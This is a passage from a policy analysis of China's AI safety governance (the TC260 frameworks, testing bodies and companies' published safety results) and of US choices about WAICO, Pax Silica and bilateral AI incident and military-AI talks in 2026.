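Chinese authorities have so far relied mostly on guidance to address misuse. In September 2025, TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Sheehan and Singer analyzed a month later. The committee warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended but did not require that developers keep sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments.

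Actual safeguards seem patchy. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Beijing-based Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient protection against use in cyberattacks. An earlier issue notes that a revision of China's Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements.

Guidance on loss of control has become more specific, but it is still guidance. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 said that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. On 14 September 2026 it released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which is available in Chinese and English. Version 3.0 includes a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on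 their own. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether its development will outpace their ability to foresee and control it. The framework also describes innovation as the first priority. The state-affiliated think tank that tested the coding models ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term.

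This guidance could still turn into rules. Wen says regulators can use the framework as a yardstick even though it is not law. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 took only four months after version 1.0 to draft a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labeling standards were in force by October 2025. Standards for AI agents may come next. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight of them. The report focuses on everyday problems such as data leaks, but it also proposes limits on how independently an agent may act.

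*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in July 2026, gives a more optimistic picture. It says China is converging with other powers on testing for extreme risks before release and reporting serious incidents quickly. TC260 also has a separate tier for advanced systems, set at around 10²⁶ calculations used in training. But the commentary says that Chinese frameworks "require" reporting, and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI "require" testing before release. TC260's framework is not mandatory, and neither the laboratory nor Concordia appears to have the power to bind other developers.

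The strongest sign that this may change came on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Developers and operators should also disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Wang promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under lighter rules. A legal duty to disclose would go well beyond current guidance, but so far it is only a plan.

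Limits on releasing model weights would be another sign, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it proposed little more than closer assessment of inherited security flaws. Version 3.0 identifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models, according to Wen's interviewer.

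Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access, but Arcesati cannot tell whether officials fear misaligned AI or the leakage of know-how. A rule that stopped only foreigners from downloading model weights would suggest that the concern is leakage. Company leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, expects Xi's speech to lead soon to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

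### Who tests the models

Any such rules would need someone to do the testing. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection as Graylin, argues that Beijing spreads AI safety work across laboratories, universities and standards bodies, as it does with semiconductors and quantum technology, so foreigners are wrong to look for a single safety institute.

Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable of these groups. It trains large models itself, so its researchers know how to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of tests. At WAIC, its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a system that continuously tests models and agents, including how they use tools. Groups in Beijing work more on deciding which risks to test for. Zeng Yi's institute studies autonomous agents and possible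 catastrophic harm.

But the Shanghai laboratory develops models, sells services and receives government support, and it may also evaluate its competitors. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. If it cannot demand access, a company could decline to have its most dangerous model examined.

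State testing bodies are also widening their scope. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. It was meant to address data leaks and hallucinations, which are ordinary reliability problems. AI Safety in China reports that a separate state-backed benchmark now also covers risks from the most advanced models. Concordia AI runs its own platform, which tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek and OpenAI.

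Chinese companies publish very little about their own safety tests. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the American research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine models had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the count goes back to 2021, when publishing such results was less common everywhere. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with a strong safety culture. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave a failing grade to DeepSeek, but also to the American company xAI and the European company Mistral.

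### Is the safety talk sincere?

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, is skeptical. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the safety commitments also helped write the standards on socialist values, as did two scientists who had co-authored a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. China Media Project concludes that the standards probably reflect how China mainly understands safety. That seems right as a description of existing law, but the overlap is weaker evidence of what the people involved believe, because large AI companies would help draft important standards whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

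Sheehan partly answers this in a July 2026 essay. He agrees that China's early regulations aimed to control information, but regulators built a system of registration, testing and technical standards to enforce them. They have since used the same tools to regulate companion chatbots and are beginning to use them for agents. In principle, officials could add a test of whether a model helps users with biological weapons without building a new system. They would still need good tests, and Sheehan considers technical research on the safety of advanced AI newer in China than in the United States.

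Several of Graylin's contacts blamed American chip controls, saying that companies short of computing power will skimp on safety. This may be partly true, but it is also a convenient argument for companies that want more chips. A chip shortage does not explain why the companies publish so few test results, since releasing the results of a finished test takes almost no computing power.

Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but not about the consequences. Shared tests could reveal something about Chinese models even if China agreed to them for diplomatic reasons. That argument works for tests of misuse or loss of control, but it would fail if "safety" in a joint agreement also covered political content, because other governments would then be endorsing censorship.

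The Chinese reaction to American calls for a slowdown gives some further evidence. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favor of slowing the development of advanced AI, and also called for tighter chip controls on China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called it "fearmongering". But *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that official attacks focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly on slowing down. Chinese experts were mostly sceptical of his motives or of whether the plan could work. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly worried about advanced AI and interested in slowing it as one response.

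That same weekend, China's minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The party can fear both uncontrolled machines and uncontrolled speech, so evidence of one fear does not rule out the other.

### Where WAICO fits in

The Chinese experts most concerned about catastrophic risk can work with foreigners outside WAICO. Yao, Xue and Zhou sit on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an agenda for AI safety research that Casper and Mindermann (2026) drafted with contributors from several countries. When Graylin asked people in Shanghai about cooperation, several volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency and possibly linked to the UN.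 He describes WAICO as a programme for infrastructure and capacity building.

China's domestic safety work is formally linked to its diplomacy. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the first two versions of TC260's framework as carrying out the GAIGI. Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries and developers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN. They thought this made the document more likely to reflect what Chinese officials really think.

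WAICO could bring the framework to other countries, since one of its functions is aligning technical standards. Members could then get useful advice on agents and on keeping weapons data out of training sets. But China has much more experience enforcing content rules than testing for catastrophic risks, so a government that asked Beijing for help with AI safety might mostly get help with content rules.

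## Whether Washington should engage, compete or stay away

Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues in detail for engaging with WAICO but recommends observer status at most. He wrote after WAICO was founded and knew who had signed. Other analysts want Washington to compete with China over AI rules or talk to Beijing directly about particular dangers. Two articles arguing for these approaches predate WAICO and do not mention it, so neither advises against joining.

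### Limited engagement with WAICO

Graylin starts with two interpretations of how WAICO relates to the UN's work on AI. In the competitive interpretation, China designed WAICO as a parallel institution to set standards and lock in dependencies before the UN produces anything binding, and it wanted the major Western democracies to be absent. In the complementary interpretation, WAICO and the UN have much the same goals and could combine their efforts. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI that would cover skills, data and affordable computing power, which closely matches WAICO's agenda for developing countries.

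Graylin thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intent and the complementary one is right about the substance of WAICO's work. He therefore prefers engagement to a boycott. The United States could seek observer status, send experts to work on standards for evaluating AI systems, and help connect WAICO's programmes with the proposed UN fund. He argues that if Washington ignores WAICO, it will leave AI capacity building in the Global South to China just as the UN has confirmed that governments want it.

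Observer status would require little of Washington, but WAICO has no public work programme, so American observers would not have much to observe. The UN fund was still a proposal when Graylin wrote. Work on evaluation standards could matter more, because a test that many countries adopt may affect which models they buy. American experts would also be most likely to encounter China's content rules in that work.

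Graylin also sets out the case against his position, but that case addresses everything his Chinese contacts asked for, not only WAICO. They most often asked that Washington take companies off its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this, while Huawei has accepted its listing as permanent. The contacts also wanted access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and offered to invest alongside Americans in AI infrastructure in developing countries.

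A sceptic would answer that each of these openings would require little of Beijing but have serious consequences for Washington. Delisting would give Chinese companies real capability in exchange for goodwill. Cooperation on safety could make censorship look legitimate, and WAICO makes Chinese standard-setting look multilateral. If China restricts exports of its best models, it will adopt the kind of policy it condemns in Washington.

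Graylin doesn't dispute this account of Beijing's motives. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. He thinks three measures that don't require trust would meet both criteria: a conditional trial delisting of a few non-sensitive companies, a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, and a set of tests that both countries recognize.

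Graylin's precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their warships had repeatedly harassed and sometimes collided with each other. Neither navy gave up any ships, but they agreed on signals and rules for maneuvering at close quarters and met regularly to discuss violations. He stresses that both governments expected to remain adversaries. He heard the comparison at a conference session on cooperation over very advanced AI, where the argument was that countries don't need the same laws and could instead agree on what counts as an incident, how to report one and which ones are urgent.

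The precedent supports a bilateral agreement better than it supports engaging with WAICO. Two navies negotiated it without an international organization, and none of the measures in Graylin's reply needs one either, so his answer to the sceptics is not in itself a reason to send an observer to Shanghai. The comparison is also weaker because AI accidents are harder for the other side to see. An American captain could see a Soviet destroyer cutting across his bow, but people outside a laboratory may not notice when a model does something dangerous inside it. An AI agreement would therefore depend much more on each side reporting its own accidents.

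Graylin thinks the more fundamental objection is that the United States, when he wrote, lacked the officials to run such an arrangement and a political coalition at home to sustain it. His Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would honor an agreement.

### Competing over the rules

On 21 May 2026, eight weeks before WAICO's founding, Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute criticized the Trump administration for treating multilateral standards bodies as an impediment to American innovation. They want the United States to take part in multilateral frameworks and shape them, even if China's participation has been more performance than substance. They don't think working only with like-minded partners is enough, though they would start by seeking common ground with Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India.

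Their reasons are largely commercial. Under one Chinese standard, developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than five percent of them contain "illegal and negative" information. If another country copied that rule, Chinese companies would already comply, but an American company would have to build a separate model for that market, stay out of it, or suppress answers to legitimate questions. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it launched a censored search engine in 2006 and withdrew in 2010. A second attempt failed after its employees protested.

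The evidence that other countries are copying such rules is thin. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organizations in 2025 and tried to lead work on 285 standards. Those figures cover other industries as well as AI, and they do not show how many proposals succeeded. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate about whether China is winning influence or just filing as many proposals as it can. They name no country that has adopted the data-sampling rule. The closest examples are joint AI standards China has announced with Laos and Cambodia, and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards as a reference for Southeast Asia.

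Wong and Fedasiuk's remedy also addresses only part of the problem. They consider infrastructure the most consequential channel of Chinese influence, and count more than $22 billion in Chinese investments and contracts for digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. A ministry with Huawei equipment in its data center and Chinese consultants in its offices may adopt Chinese rules simply because that is convenient. More American delegates at standards meetings would not change this. A cheaper or better American offer might, but they don't propose one.

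Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama want democracies to compete for a different reason, to protect free speech. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (2025), published seven months before the founding, they warn that others may define the future of speech if democracies do not act. The commercial and free-speech arguments can lead to different policies. If a company agreed to censor its model for a foreign market, it would keep its sales there, which would address the commercial concern but make the free-speech concern worse.

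### Talking to Beijing directly

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, expects American hostility to global AI governance to increase China's influence in international organizations, though he thinks those organizations may become less influential. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, November 2025), he argues that solving the hard problems will require the direct involvement of the United States and China. He therefore favors bilateral cooperation, but does not necessarily oppose WAICO.

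Werbach's clearest candidate for cooperation is the safety of the most advanced models. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent accidental nuclear escalation because it would have hurt both. Werbach thinks the United States and China likewise want to avoid AI systems that act in ways their creators did not intend. He cites a pledge Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. He calls it a signed agreement, but the two leaders only affirmed the principle.

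Werbach also explains why such talks may stay narrow. An AI system that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous in an enemy's hands but useful in one's own, and he thinks neither government is likely to give up that ability. Accidents and attacks by third parties are therefore easier to discuss than the two countries' own weapons. Graylin similarly concluded in Shanghai that proposals about criminals and terrorists would do better than proposals about loss of control.

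Werbach also sees other openings, some of them well beyond safety. The two countries could standardize how they assess AI systems, which would be mostly technical work. They could also research open-weight models, including ways to trace which model a hostile group has used. Werbach thinks the Trump administration may be closer to China than to most Western democracies on government use of facial recognition and large-scale data analysis, and that the two countries might therefore jointly oppose international limits on these uses. An analyst who fears the spread of Chinese norms would see that possibility as a reason to keep the talks narrow.

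| Author | Timing | Advice on WAICO | Advice on other bodies | Advice on bilateral talks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graylin | After the founding | Observer status and technical work | Link WAICO's programmes to the proposed UN fund | Shared incident vocabulary, joint tests, trial delisting |
| Wong and Fedasiuk | May 2026, before the founding | None | Take part and contest China's influence | None |
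| Werbach | November 2025, before the founding | None | None; expects them to lose influence | Frontier safety, assessments and other shared interests |

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Wong and Fedasiuk say export controls have dominated the international part of the plan since then. Washington has also formed its own groups.

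About two dozen countries have joined Pax Silica, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects and that Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 is looser. Its 35 signatories expressed a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

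In mid-August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) revealed a draft State Department letter to those 35 countries. Without naming China, officials planned to warn them that Washington would exclude any country that also signed up for the Chinese alternative. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote, in a passage that Stanciuc quotes. They called signing the Pax Silica declaration a "commitment" and not just a subscription, although the framework is not binding.

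The draft letter was undated, and the State Department declined to comment on it. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether officials would change the text first. It was still unsent on 17 August, according to Diarra (2026) in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*.

### What a forced choice would mean for Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which alarmed officials in Washington, according to Reuters. The State Department had celebrated Kazakhstan's entry into Pax Silica in June as the first by a Central Asian state. Kazakhstan has significant reserves of minerals that makers of advanced chips need, and China used its dominance of such minerals to retaliate during the tariff war. Xinhua reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said at the Shanghai conference in July that WAICO could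 become a leading international institution for AI.

An ultimatum could make Pax Silica more dependable. WAICO's members commit to a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI development, so a government that belongs to both might hesitate to join export controls against China. The threat could also discourage other partners from following Kazakhstan into WAICO. Choosing Pax Silica might be fairly easy for Kazakhstan, because a state that has signed the WAICO agreement can decline to ratify it.

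Washington would lose a lot if Kazakhstan chose WAICO over Pax Silica, which is a real possibility because the country borders both China and Russia. Pax Silica would lose a source of minerals, and securing minerals is one of its purposes. WAICO does not sell minerals or control exports, so Washington would be giving up a supplier mainly to keep Kazakhstan out of training and technical programmes.

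The same rule would apply to countries that might join Pax Silica later. Malaysia, for example, is a founder of WAICO and a major center for packaging and testing chips. If WAICO membership disqualified it, the United States would keep a useful country out of its own supply-chain group. Washington could get most of what it wants by asking Kazakhstan for specific commitments on minerals and export controls, without raising WAICO.

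### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Under Biden, American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. AI attracted little attention at their May summit in Beijing, according to *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), a strongly opinionated Washington Examiner article.

The September summit in Washington produced more. Four days before it ended on 25 September, news came that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip controls out of it. Trump and Xi then agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November. *China and the US agree to set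 up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) adds that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

The White House said both governments would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments have not explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each must tell the other. Until they do, an official who learns of an accident has no agreed basis for deciding whether to call. Graylin's shared incident vocabulary would fill this gap.

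Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Werbach had suggested similar work on assessments a year earlier. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

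Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but his descriptions of the pledge differ. In the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. The broader wording could cover a single drone choosing a target, while the narrower one would not cover most autonomous weapons. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

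China's account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions or a separate session of the dialogue due that month.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. AsiaOne also reports that Bessent considers the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing went ahead with the meeting anyway, so tighter chip controls have not prevented talks so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

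Washington has therefore been combining competition with direct talks. In August it was preparing to tell its partners not to join China's AI organization, and in September it agreed to a new AI dialogue with China. The two policies are compatible, since a country can discuss accidents with a rival without joining the rival's institutions. But a government in Astana or Kuala Lumpur might reasonably ask why it should have fewer dealings with Beijing on AI than Washington does.
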